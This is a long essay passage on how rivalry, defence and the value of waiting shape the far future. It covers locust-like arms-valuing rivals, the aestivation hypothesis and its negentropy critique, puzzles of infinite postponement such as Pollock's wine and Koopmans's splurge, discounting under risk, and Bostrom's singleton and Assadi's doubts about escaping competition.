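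The second problem is that some rivals don't want to disarm. The strategy-stealing assumption, that good agents can copy whatever works for their rivals, may fail against them. It holds in Carlsmith's example of an agent that wants happiness and another that wants paperclips. They can expand and arm in exactly the same way, and they can also agree to stop, because each wants as many resources as possible left over at the end. A locust-like agent enjoys building weapons and has no final use for the resources in mind, so by disarming it would give up what it wants and get nothing in return.

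Copying a locust doesn't work either. Suppose A and a locust have 100 units each, m is 1, and the locust puts everything into arms. If A did the same, nobody would produce anything and A would have nothing to consume. A does best by putting 41 units into arms and producing 59 units of goods. The locust takes 42 of these and A consumes the other 17, whereas A would consume 50 if its rival also wanted to consume. If m is 0.25, A consumes 33 units against the locust and 80 against a rival that wants to consume.

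A strong defence reduces the losses a locust causes, but they remain large. In the model behind the table of defensive edges, an ordinary rival deprives A of only 2% of its harvest when A has an edge of 99. Against a locust that spends its whole income on attacking, A spends 9% on defence and loses another 10% to raids. With an edge of 9, A keeps only 44% of its harvest after spending on defence.

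One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space is defence-dominant in most respects at about 80%, and so estimated that leaving locusts free to compete would lose about 20% of the future's value. This assumes that locusts do no damage where defence is strong. If an edge of 99 counts as defence-dominant, the model gives a 19% loss in those cases, which raises the expected loss to about 35%. The 80% is a guess, and nobody has measured the edge in an interstellar war.

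The same reader named *vacuum decay* as a danger that no local defence could stop. In this hypothetical process, empty space falls into a lower energy state, and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. If anyone could trigger it, an agent with few resources could destroy everyone else's. Ćirković objects that physicists don't know whether space is unstable in this way.

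Carlsmith adds that rivals other than locusts can also have an advantage. An agent may be at a disadvantage because it refuses to lie or break treaties when its rival is willing to do both, because it has to protect fragile human bodies, or because it stops to reflect while others act. He concedes that the argument from locusts is a little unfair, because it picks the most awkward opponent out of every possible set of values, and competition may never produce that opponent.

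Selection could gradually favour locusts, because agents who come to value power for its own sake may do better than those who want it only for something else. Ćirković makes a similar point in the same reply in which he predicts peace among the stars. He writes that an agent that wanted only spaceships would easily defeat one that wanted only paperclips, and would leave more descendants with its values. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require preventing locusts from arising or growing powerful, though he finds the control this would take frightening.

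### When arming leaves nothing to consume

The treadmill argument still applies after growth ends, though in a weaker form, if rivals can reach one another's holdings, defenders have no large advantage, and the rivals can't or won't agree to disarm. During growth, an investor's lead over a consumer compounds without limit. Once growth has ended, a rival that always puts all its resources into arms never builds more than twice the arsenal of one that puts in half. Two equal rivals that each put half into arms can consume the other half indefinitely while their shares stay constant.

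The lead can compound again if the attacker captures territory and uses its resources for the next attack, as A did in the valley when its men moved the boundary stones. Having very many rivals also leaves little for consumption, even if no territory changes hands, because they spend almost everything on arms. This may not last. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) finds that rivals can live without a ruler only if superiority in arms is not too decisive and incomes stay above what they need to survive. Otherwise their arrangement falls apart or gives way to a hierarchy. If ten rivals spend nine tenths of their resources on arms and each needs a fifth of its resources to live, some of them will disappear. The survivors can then spend less on arms, and if only one is left, it needs none.

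All these percentages are shares of a yearly income, such as a harvest or a star's light. Guarding a fixed store of fuel is harder, because nothing replaces what the guards use. Spending 2% of the remaining store on guards each year would use up half of it in 34 years. To have 90% left after a million years, an owner can spend only about a ten-millionth of the store on guards each year.

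## Waiting for a colder universe before computing

An owner might want to keep fuel for much longer than a million years, because the same fuel may power more computation in a colder universe. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings, and the expansion of the universe keeps cooling the radiation that fills space. A civilisation that runs its thoughts and experiences on computers might therefore settle every galaxy it can reach, store the resources it finds, and then do almost nothing for hundreds of billions of years.

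### Dyson's hibernation scheme

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that life could last forever on a finite supply of energy if it slept for longer and longer periods. In a simplified version of his scheme, a civilisation wakes each time the universe has cooled to half its previous temperature and performs the same number of erasures as before. Each waking period then needs half as much energy as the last. If the first uses one unit, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds two units. The civilisation has to sleep because a cold body radiates heat too slowly to stay active continuously.

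Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, objected that anything that hibernates needs an alarm clock, which uses some power and must eventually fail. Constant dark energy also imposes a minimum temperature. Once the universe has cooled that far, each waking period uses as much energy as the last, so any finite store runs out. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* finds that hibernation could work if the universe's expansion were slowing down, but that no pattern of sleep works with constant dark energy. Dyson later defended his core argument by replacing digital computers with analogue ones, according to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), but the scheme still fails if the expansion keeps accelerating.

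### One long sleep

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, accept that there is a minimum temperature and propose one long sleep instead of many. They call this *aestivation*, the term for animals sleeping through a hot summer, and suggest it could explain why astronomers see no older civilisations. The table shows their timetable.

| Stage | Temperature of the background radiation | Years from now | Erasures per joule, compared with today |
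|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.7 K | 0 | 1 |
| Further cooling no longer reduces memory errors | 10⁻⁸ K | 270 billion | 270 million |
| The radiation reaches its final temperature | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 1.4 trillion | 10³⁰ |

The exact dates depend on the rate of expansion. If distances double every 12 billion years, the temperature halves just as often, and the two dates become about 340 billion and 1.2 trillion years.

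A computer stores a bit by keeping something, such as an electron, on one side of an energy barrier. Heat can knock the electron over the barrier, and cooling makes this rarer. But the electron can also *tunnel* through the barrier, a quantum effect that cooling does not prevent. In the memory that Sandberg and his co-authors consider, tunnelling becomes the main problem at about 10⁻⁸ K, so they suggest that a civilisation might wake when the universe has cooled to that temperature. It has no reason to sleep beyond the second date, when its surroundings stop getting colder.

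With a multiplier of 10³⁰, the mass of the Earth could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. But a civilisation could hardly use the full multiplier, because computing warms it up. Sandberg and colleagues imagine one filling a supercluster of galaxies with a radius of about 160 million light-years. Near the final temperature, it would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to escape. They consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic. At that temperature the civilisation could run on the output of one large power station, and its energy store would last 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years if matter survives that long. If protons decay after 10³³ years, it must use its store faster and so runs warmer. The gain over computing today then falls from 270 million-fold to about 360,000-fold.

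Even this gain is larger than what conquest could add. By their figures, a civilisation whose probes travel at 99% of the speed of light can reach about 70,000 times as much mass as one supercluster contains. An owner of a single supercluster that waits can therefore do more computation than an owner of the whole reachable universe that spends everything immediately. An owner that expands first and then waits does better than either.

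### Agreeing to wait

Sandberg and his co-authors list six assumptions. Three mainly help explain why nobody has seen any aliens: some civilisations arose long before ours, some of these aestivate, and aestivating civilisations are hard to see. The other three apply to any civilisation that wants to save resources for a colder universe. It must be able to take control of a large volume of space, solve its internal coordination problems, and hold its territory against others.

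Coordination is difficult because the return on waiting is low. If the temperature halves every 12 billion years, the amount of computation a joule allows grows by about one part in 17 billion a year. Any member of a civilisation with a higher discount rate would rather compute now. Sandberg and his co-authors answer that a civilisation could switch itself off, so that the wait would feel like an instant and there would be little to discount. But a member who stayed awake could use up shared resources while everyone else slept. They therefore treat each civilisation as a singleton, or something close to one, which would leave automatic guards in charge. These guards would also stop its own members from starting early.

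Dividing the store would make agreement less important. An impatient member could then burn its own part, and the others would still have theirs.

### Entropy can go somewhere other than the sky

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that this reasoning is wrong about the physics of the present universe. Erasing a bit moves *entropy*, a measure of disorder, out of a computer's memory and into something else. The 2017 argument rests on the assumption that the entropy must go into the background radiation, and the energy needed to put it there depends on the radiation's temperature. But entropy can also go into matter that has not yet reached equilibrium, such as a hot object beside a cold one.

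As heat flows from a kilogram of water at 80°C to another at 20°C, an ideal engine could use the flow to erase about 3.8 × 10²⁴ bits before both reached 50°C. This number depends only on the water, so it would be the same in a trillion years if insulation kept the two temperatures apart until then. All the heat is still in the water afterwards, so the owner keeps any benefit that a colder sky might later bring.

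The scarce resource is therefore *negentropy*, the gap between the entropy that matter has and the most it could have. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory, whenever it is used. The present universe has enormous amounts of it. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting brings no advantage until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop that matter from wasting negentropy, and has used the matter up, so that everything it owns is at the same temperature.

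### Why patience pays once matter is exhausted

Suppose a civilisation has met both conditions and its matter is at temperature T_R, while the sky has cooled to a lower temperature T. It can now run an engine on the difference between the two. An ideal engine turns the fraction 1 − T/T_R of the heat it takes in into useful work, and this fraction falls as the matter cools. The total work it does before the matter is as cold as the sky is C × T × [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)], where C is the matter's heat capacity, the heat it gives up per degree of cooling. Each erasure takes kT ln 2, so the number of erasures is

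N = C / (k ln 2) × [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)]

The part in square brackets is 0.31 if the matter is twice as hot as the sky, and 94 if it is 100 times as hot. A civilisation that waits for the larger ratio gets about 300 times as many erasures from the same matter.

An impatient civilisation would run its engine whenever the sky got a little colder. The next table follows matter that starts at the same temperature as the sky, as the sky cools to a hundredth of that temperature. The civilisation runs the engine one or more times, each time after the sky has cooled by the same factor.

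| Times the engine runs | Total erasures, in units of C / (k ln 2) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.11 |

Each run of the engine cools the matter to the temperature of the sky and wastes the larger temperature difference that would have developed later. A civilisation that runs the engine continuously gets almost nothing from it. In this late period, the incentive to wait is as strong as Sandberg and his co-authors claimed.

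A civilisation can also postpone that period. Bennett and his co-authors suggest that it could build large insulated containers to trap some of the background radiation, and put its entropy there instead of into the open sky. It could continue for as long as it found more matter to build with. The cooling sky is therefore another reason to seize matter, even matter with no useful energy left.

If the critique is right, a civilisation could compute as soon as it had resources and still collect most of the later bonus. This applies fully only to ideal processes that leak no heat, because heat that escapes into today's sky is lost for later use. Minds on carefully insulated computers could therefore consume early and lose almost nothing, but people with warm bodies on sunlit planets could not, because they lose nearly all the heat they produce.

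Computing quickly also uses more resources, because the entropy each step creates is roughly inversely proportional to the time the step takes. Hanson concludes in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that aliens might prefer to run slowly, but should start as soon as possible.

### The dispute since 2019

Sandberg told his critics that they had summarised his argument fairly. Wiblin and Harris (2018) had presented the idea in an interview with him, *Where are the aliens?*, and in April 2019 the page carried a warning that the new paper strongly disputed it.

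Two papers from 2026 discuss the critique without refuting it. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, reports both sides and proposes looking for civilisations that compute now in the cold outer parts of planetary systems. Computers at 10 K can perform thirty times as many erasures per joule as computers at room temperature, so moving outwards gives some of the benefit of waiting. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, counts low-entropy matter as a place to put entropy, as the critics do. With constant dark energy, he calculates that a civilisation in one region can perform at most about 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations, whether the entropy goes into heat or into matter. The critique therefore changes when a civilisation can use its resources, but the total number of operations is still limited.

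Large black holes are another reason not to wait for the sky to cool. The more mass a black hole has, the colder it is, and one with a billion times the Sun's mass is at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K. Sandberg et al. estimate that the background radiation will take 520 billion years to get that cold. A civilisation that could drop its waste heat into such a black hole would already have a colder sink than the sky will be after the 270 billion years that Sandberg et al. propose waiting. Gurses also treats large black holes as cold sinks, though nobody knows how to use one this way.

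The coldest part of the timetable also relies on untested physics. Bennett and his co-authors note that experiments have shown only that a photon's mass is less than 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts. A mass just below that limit would start to matter at about 10⁻¹⁴ K, far above the final temperature.

I think the critics are right about the present universe, but the original argument still applies to a civilisation that has used up its matter, and to one that cannot compute without leaking heat. While waiting, either civilisation may use more of its resources on security than on anything else.

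### Guarding an unspent store

Machines that only keep watch over a store of matter would use little of it if the owner could convert all its mass into energy. If the store had the mass of the Sun, machines that used as much power as the Sun gives off today would consume less than 2% of it in 270 billion years. If the owner could only fuse hydrogen, which releases 0.7% of its mass as energy, the same machines would use up the whole store in about 105 billion years.

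An equally rich neighbour could make defence use far more resources. In the arming model, two equal rivals may each put half of their resources into arms. Suppose they put half of what is left into new weapons whenever the old ones wear out. After 28 rounds, each has lost as much as it could gain by waiting for the sky to cool to 10⁻⁸ K, so waiting is worthwhile only if weapons last nearly ten billion years. If each round takes 1% of the store instead, weapons need to last about 140 million years.

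If an owner has more than one chance in 17 billion each year of losing its entire store, it can expect to get more by spending now than by waiting. The risk continues even if the owner switches itself off while it waits.

Sandberg and his co-authors are fairly optimistic about defence, partly because, as Ćirković argued in his reply to Torres, invaders must bring their forces a long way and defenders can destroy the spoils. Guards could also keep many copies of themselves and slowly add more, which would give them some chance of surviving indefinitely. The authors admit that the threat to destroy the spoils would not deter everyone. A civilisation that wanted to prevent suffering might attack a neighbour that planned to cause a great deal of it, and would be glad to see the neighbour's resources destroyed.

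By the time the sleepers wake, the expansion of space will have cut off their group of galaxies from all the others. Any remaining rivals would be within the group, including new species that evolve while the owner sleeps. A newcomer would be defending its own home, but the guards could call in help from an ever wider region. Sandberg and his co-authors suggest that the owner might ignore small newcomers, prevent them from arising, or forbid them to launch self-copying probes. So even a peaceful owner might have to police everyone living in its territory.

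Garrett points out that a sleeping civilisation still needs machines to monitor, maintain and compute while it sleeps. Hanson also thinks that watching for attacks and responding to them would require substantial activity throughout the wait.

Shulman saw this problem in 2012, in a discussion of his essay on the Eudaimonians and Locusts. He could imagine defensive needs interfering with a plan to extract energy slowly over trillions of years, but he pointed out that the owner could at least use its resources quickly for computation. Even at the universe's present temperature, converting the mass of the Earth into energy would power about 2 × 10⁶⁴ erasures. At room temperature, the world's present energy supply would take about 10²³ years to power that many. An owner forced to use its resources early would lose most of the computation it could have done by waiting, but it could still do an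 enormous amount.

How long an owner should wait depends on dark energy. If the universe has a final temperature, the owner knows when waiting will stop helping. If dark energy fades and the expansion slows without reversing, the sky could keep getting colder forever. Sandberg and his co-authors think an owner should then wait until its matter starts to decay or its own heat cancels the benefit of a colder sky. Without such a limit, the owner would always gain by waiting longer.

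## When it is always better to wait one more day

An owner who always gains by waiting may never use what it owns, even if it has no enemies. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock posed this problem as a puzzle, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), about when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever instead of eventually going bad like ordinary fine wine. A mortal owner could drink it near the end of life, while still healthy, but an immortal owner has no deadline, and whatever day it chooses, the wine would have been better a day later.

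Spending a little at a time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three investors earn 5% a year and consume a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of their returns. After about 160 years, the second has consumed more in total than the first, and by about year 300 the third has overtaken the second. Somebody who consumed an even smaller fraction would eventually overtake all three. But the pattern doesn't extend to zero, because an investor who never consumes anything has a lower total than all the others.

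### A series of good deals

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes someone who reaches the worst possible outcome through choices that each look sensible. In the puzzle "Trumped", Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends tomorrow in Hell. He would then return to Purgatory forever. A day in Heaven is as pleasant as a day in Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, before he has seen Heaven, God offers him two more days there in exchange for one more day in Hell. The table counts a day in Heaven as +1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0.

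| Deals accepted | Days in Hell | Days in Heaven afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | +100 |
| All of them | Endless | 0 | Negative without limit |

Each deal improves Donald's total by a day, so he accepts every one. But he collects his days in Heaven only after he turns a deal down, so he never collects them. Accepting every deal is therefore worse than accepting none, even though the total rises without limit as he accepts more.

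According to Arntzenius and colleagues, Donald's mistake is judging each deal without considering whether he will accept the later ones. A deal gains him a day only if he eventually stops accepting deals. If he is going to accept every later offer too, today's deal brings him only a day in Hell.

### Koopmans's postponed splurge

The same problem appeared in the theory of economic growth. In 1965 Tjalling Koopmans looked for the saving plan that would do the most good over an endless future, and found that under some assumptions there isn't one. *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell, 2005) sets out these assumptions. The planner doesn't discount, so satisfaction counts equally whenever it occurs. Every person also counts equally, so a larger generation gets more weight. The population grows by a fixed percentage every year, forever. Doubling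 both labour and capital doubles output, while adding capital alone brings diminishing returns.

Suppose 100 people already have the golden-rule amount of capital per head, which gives the highest lasting consumption, and their numbers grow by 1% a year. Capital must then grow by 1% a year to keep the amount per head constant, and at the golden rule an additional unit of capital also earns 1% a year. If each of the 100 people gives up one unit of consumption and invests it, the extra capital grows as fast as the population, so it stays at one unit per head. A century later, 272 people could each consume an extra unit, and after 500 years about 14,800 people could. The planner can always let more people consume the extra unit by waiting longer, but if the planner waits forever, nobody consumes it and the first 100 people gave up their consumption for no benefit.

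This reasoning applies to any plan, so saving more always looks better. Koopmans called the result "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". If the world had a known last day, there would be a best plan, in which people consume all the remaining capital by the end. But as the last day moves further away, the amount they would consume at the start falls towards zero.

Koopmans found that a best plan does exist if the planner looks only at average satisfaction in each period and ignores how many people are alive. Zero is then the lowest discount rate that works. Counting people equally in a growing population has the same effect as a negative rate, because later periods have more people and so get more weight. To offset this, the planner must discount each person's satisfaction by at least the rate of population growth. With 1% annual growth, somebody alive in 500 years would count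 for at most 1/148 as much as somebody alive today.

Koopmans concluded that there seemed to be no way to give everyone equal weight if the population grows indefinitely. He suggested that an endless future puts mathematical limits on which ethical principles people can apply, though he noted that Ramsey had found a fair solution for a constant population. That exception is important because a population can't grow by a fixed percentage forever, any more than energy use can. The paradox shows that the planner's principles fail under such impossible growth, but they may still work without it.

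Shiell proposes keeping equal weights and ruling out any plan in which consumption ever falls. Consumption would have to fall after a splurge, so nobody would save for one. Instead, it would rise gradually to the golden rule level and stay there. Shiell describes this as a contract in which early generations save and later ones agree to consume no more than the golden rule level. The drawback is that more consumption is no longer always better, since the contract would forbid a harmless feast if people had to return to ordinary meals the next day.

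### Binding oneself to a date

Donald could escape his trap by committing in advance to refuse the hundredth deal. Arntzenius and colleagues defend this kind of commitment with a harder puzzle, in which the agent does think about later choices.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. She cares most about staying, and after that she wants as much apple as possible. Satan tells her to consider the first piece by itself. If she takes only finitely many others, one more can't get her expelled. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway and may as well have the extra piece. The same argument applies to every piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

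Satan's reasoning would be sound if the number of pieces were finite. Some combination would have to be the best, and it would include every piece that always improves the result. With infinitely many pieces there is no best combination, so the argument fails. If Eve decides in a single choice which pieces to take, she can take a million and stay.

If Eve has to choose one piece at a time, she needs a way to bind herself. A resolution to stop at a million won't hold, because the next piece will be just as tempting and taking it still won't by itself get her expelled. If she also knows that taking a piece now won't affect what she does later, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take every piece. They deny that this makes her irrational, because each decision is correct and they reject any further rule for judging the series as a whole. In their view, she suffers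 because she cannot control her future self.

Binding usually helps people who expect their wishes to change, like Ulysses before he heard the Sirens, but Eve's wishes stay the same. Arntzenius and colleagues try to make their verdict easier to accept by replacing her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, who all want what is best for Eve and each decide about one piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he recommends taking piece 37, and the others reason the same way. Some decision theorists would tell him to refuse, because his refusal would be evidence that similar advisers will refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this because his refusal wouldn't cause the other advisers to refuse.

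A commitment of this kind has to be almost perfect. If Eve still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she is certain to end up with infinitely many. The owner of the wine has an easier task, because giving in and drinking once empties the bottle. Donald's task depends on whether God would return with new offers after a refusal, which the puzzle leaves open.

A binding contract also doesn't settle which date to choose, because a contract to open the bottle in ten years is worse than one to open it in eleven. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that in such cases there is no answer to what one should do. The options can only be ranked, with later dates better than earlier ones and any date better than never.

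### Accepting something good enough

If there is no best date, the owner could settle for one that is good enough. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) points out a difficulty with this. Suppose an agent can produce value only once: one unit now, two if it waits a step, three if it waits another, and so on. If ten units are good enough, the agent may take them at the tenth step, but it may also wait, because a better result will then be available. The same is true at every later step, so the agent could make an acceptable choice every time and still produce nothing.

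The encyclopedia's solution is to judge whole strategies instead of single steps. "Stop at step ten" and "stop at step 1,000" both pass the test, but "never stop" fails.

Pollock's later work *Against Optimality* supports this approach. Pollock argues that rational agents should choose plans rather than isolated actions, and that nobody should demand the best possible plan. Outside simple problems, one can nearly always improve a plan by adding steps that achieve an unrelated goal. For instance, a delivery robot's plan to take a document to an office becomes better if the robot also recharges its battery afterwards.

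But an owner that replaced its plan whenever it thought of a better one would still never drink the wine. After choosing a good enough date, it has to stop reconsidering. This takes less than the perfect self-control Eve needs. For a single bottle, a habit of following plans without reconsidering them might be enough.

### Saving when nobody knows how long the world will last

In *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, Rendall (2018) argues that people who gave the future equal weight would not get trapped in endless saving, whether each generation succeeded in doing the most good or only tried to.

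Rendall gives one of his reasons in a related conference paper, *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*. He argues that a moral rule must apply to everyone in a similar position. If people today ought to invest nearly all their income, so should each generation after them, and everyone would be poor forever, which no plausible moral theory could require. He accepts that in theory it might be best for people to impoverish themselves to give small benefits to rich future generations, but he thinks the practical aim of a sensible theory would be a decent standard of living in every generation.

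Generations are also better placed than Eve's advisers. An adviser who expects all the others to take their pieces still does best to take his own, but a generation that expects all its successors to save everything does more good by consuming, because nobody would ever enjoy what it saved. Endless saving therefore can't continue among generations that foresee it. It might still continue if each generation wrongly expected the next to start spending, but that is hard to reconcile with Rendall's claim about people who merely try to do the most good.

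He also doubts that investments keep producing returns for thousands of years, and asks whether people today would be much better off if the ancient Greeks or Romans had invested more. He thinks cultural achievements and an unspoiled planet are more likely to benefit the distant future. If he is right about investment, the gain from waiting shrinks over time on its own.

Rendall sees a different problem with equal weighting. Under it, people can't know how much to save unless they can foresee when the world will end. If they knew the date, they could use up their capital just in time. Planning for 500 years wastes most of their saving if the world ends in 50, and planning for 50 leaves their descendants too little if it lasts for 500. He considers discounting a defensible response, provided people also adopt a rule against risking catastrophe. Without the rule, discounting could justify causing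 a disaster 500 years from now for a trivial gain, because at a rate of 3% it counts for about a three-millionth of the same disaster today.

### When the risk of loss ends the wait

People who can't foresee the end may still be able to estimate how likely it is each year. Suppose waiting raises the value of a resource by a fraction g a year, and the chance of losing all of it is h a year. Waiting a year then multiplies its expected value by roughly 1 + g − h. To maximize expected value, an owner should wait while g exceeds h and spend when g falls to h.

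In the table, g starts at 3% and falls by one percentage point per century, while h stays at 1%.

| Year | Gain from waiting (g) | Value if the resource survives | Chance that it survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 100 | 2% | 12.2 | 37% | 4.5 |
| 200 | 1% | 54.6 | 14% | 7.4 |
| 300 | 0% | 90.0 | 5% | 4.5 |

The owner should spend in year 200, when g reaches 1%. The resource would keep improving for another century, but the risk of losing it would outweigh the improvement.

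The rule gives the best average result, but an owner that follows it has an 86% chance of losing everything before it spends anything. Many owners would prefer to spend sooner. If an owner has to quadruple its resources to double its satisfaction, each year of waiting raises its satisfaction by only half of g, so it should spend when g is 2%, in year 100.

Risk does not always end the wait. If g stayed at 3% and h at 1%, expected value would rise by 2% a year forever, so an owner following the rule would never spend. The owner would be certain to lose the resource eventually without spending it, just as Donald never collects his days in Heaven. A steady risk is sure to end the wait only if the growth rate keeps falling towards zero. For settlers who spread through space at a constant speed, the growth rate after t years is 3/t, so a risk of 1% a year ends the wait after 300 years, and a risk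 of one in a million a year ends it after three million.

Discounting works the same way as risk. An owner with a discount rate ρ should spend when g falls to ρ + h. Suppose there is no risk and the wine's quality rises by the same number of points every year, so that its growth rate in year t is 1/t. An owner with a discount rate of 1% drinks it in year 100, and one with a rate of 0.1% drinks it in year 1,000. But if the wine improves by 2% every year, neither owner ever drinks it. They could adopt a discount rate above 2% to end the wait, but they would then also care less about everything else in the future.

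### A limit on what waiting can gain

The gain from waiting must eventually shrink if value has a maximum. Suppose the quality of the wine in year t is

100 × t / (t + 1)

The wine's quality is 90 in year 9 and 99 in year 99, and it never quite reaches 100. The wine still improves every year, so an owner who only compares this year with the next will never drink it. But the limit of 100 makes it easier to say what is good enough, because an owner who drinks the wine in year 99 gives up less than one point by not waiting longer. The limit also means that even a small risk is enough to determine when to drink the wine. If the owner has a 1% chance of losing the bottle each year, the best time to drink it is year 9 or 10.

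Some decision theorists hold that every rational agent's scale of value must have a maximum, but Arntzenius and colleagues would rather not require this. They imagine a Methuselah who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but no scale with a maximum can represent them. Setting a maximum for each person would not remove Koopmans's paradox either. Shiell assumes such a maximum, and the splurge still becomes more valuable with delay, because the number of people who share it has no limit.

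A physical limit doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Camacho, Ruan and Zou (2025), in *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction*, study an economy in which the return on capital doesn't fall as it accumulates, but capital cannot exceed a maximum amount. Each unit of capital produces A per year and loses δ to wear. A planner with a discount rate ρ below A − δ builds capital up to the maximum in a finite time T. From then on, the planner consumes everything except what is needed to replace worn-out capital.

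During the build-up, consumption grows at the rate q = (A − δ − ρ)/σ, where σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the economy starts with a fraction k₀ of the maximum capital, T is the solution of

(A − δ)e^(−qT) − qe^(−(A−δ)T) = k₀(A − δ − q)

Suppose A is 10%, δ is 5% and ρ is 1%. Let σ be 0.5, which means that quadrupling consumption doubles satisfaction. Without a limit on capital, this planner would have the same problem as the owner of the wine. Postponing a splurge for a year would make it 5% larger and 2.5% more satisfying, while discounting would reduce the value of that satisfaction by only 1%. The planner would gain about 1.5% from every year of delay, so there would be no best plan.

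With the limit, and starting from a tenth of the maximum, the planner consumes 3% of output in the first year and increases consumption by 8% each year after that. The economy reaches the maximum after 64 years. It then consumes half its output and uses the other half for replacement. Each year it consumes ten times as much as it could have if it had stayed at its original size.

A more patient planner reaches the golden rule sooner. T falls to about 59 years as the discount rate approaches zero, though even a planner that consumed nothing on the way would need 46 years. Once the economy is there, further saving can't add any capital, so even the most patient planner has no reason to continue accumulating. A planner with a discount rate above 5% never gets there because it lets capital and consumption shrink, and at 7.5% or more it invests nothing.

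The result depends on the economy reaching its limit, whereas the wine never reaches a quality of 100. The universe's final temperature, if it has one, would similarly end the benefit of waiting to compute with less energy, at least for practical purposes. Camacho and colleagues concede that knowledge and other intangible capital may have no clear maximum, though they still need investment and storage. Their economy also has a single planner, who can consume the surplus once capital reaches its limit because no rival is using its own surplus to take the capital away.

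## A single power without rivals

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls a planner without rivals a singleton, which he defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the main features of its territory, including taxes and the division of land. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens could reach it. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another, as galaxy groups eventually will be.

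A singleton can take several forms, and it need not be a dictator or even a single mind. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody could overthrow, which might enforce a few background rules and otherwise leave people alone. A moral code could also work if it required its followers to favour one another, which would give everybody else a reason to join. All these forms can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. In an early email about the idea, Bostrom (1998) wrote that a singleton rules out Hanson's wasteful race to colonise space. He added that the idea leaves open what a singleton's efficiency is for, so a singleton might not spend its resources on anything people would recognise as worthwhile.

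### Changing what selection favours

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argued that under some conditions only global coordination could stop selection from removing what people value. This would require changing which ways of life succeed, for instance by taxing people who only work and supporting those who also make art or spend time with friends.

Suppose a country has two equally rich groups. The first only works, and its wealth grows by 3% a year. The second also spends on art and friendship, and its wealth grows by 2%. If the government moves half a percent of the first group's wealth to the second each year, both grow at 2.5% and neither displaces the other. But a neighbouring country where everybody only works still grows at 3%. If the two countries start out equally rich, the neighbour will be about 11 times as rich after 500 years. The tax protects art and friendship in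 the long run only if it covers everyone who could compete, which requires a singleton or something close to one.

The argument assumes that the richer neighbour can take over. Secure property would prevent this, which is why Assadi's list of things that could stop competitive pressure includes a strong advantage for defenders, as well as world government and coordination among several powers.

### Assadi's doubts about each way out

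The largest political units have grown from bands of foragers to empires and superpowers. Bostrom sees this trend as a reason to expect a singleton, which he thinks more likely than not. Assadi discusses the same trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can still support life.

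Countries might voluntarily hand over power to a global institution, but today's global institutions mostly cannot use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency can do little more than withhold help with nuclear power from a country it suspects of building a bomb. One country might instead conquer the rest after a burst of growth. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. But several countries might accelerate together, and even 95% of world output might not be enough to conquer the rest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

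Independent parties can sometimes coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day. They policed the system themselves. States find this harder because they keep secrets and cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would win a war 60% of the time. They could avoid fighting by giving that country 60% of the disputed resources, but those resources would make it stronger, and it could then demand more.

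One proposed solution is for rivals to jointly build robots that enforce their agreements. Assadi doubts that the rivals could trust these robots, and cites a 2015 contest in which programmers hid malicious code in innocent-looking software for checking nuclear disarmament. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

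Defence has protected some ways of life in the past. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers on the continents, but could not reach the Andaman Islands until they had ocean-going ships. Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defenders as strongly. Even if it does, groups may have to give up consumption for a long time before they are safe.

Assadi turns the list into a lower bound on the chance that competition, and not anyone's choice, determines the future:

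P(competition decides) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

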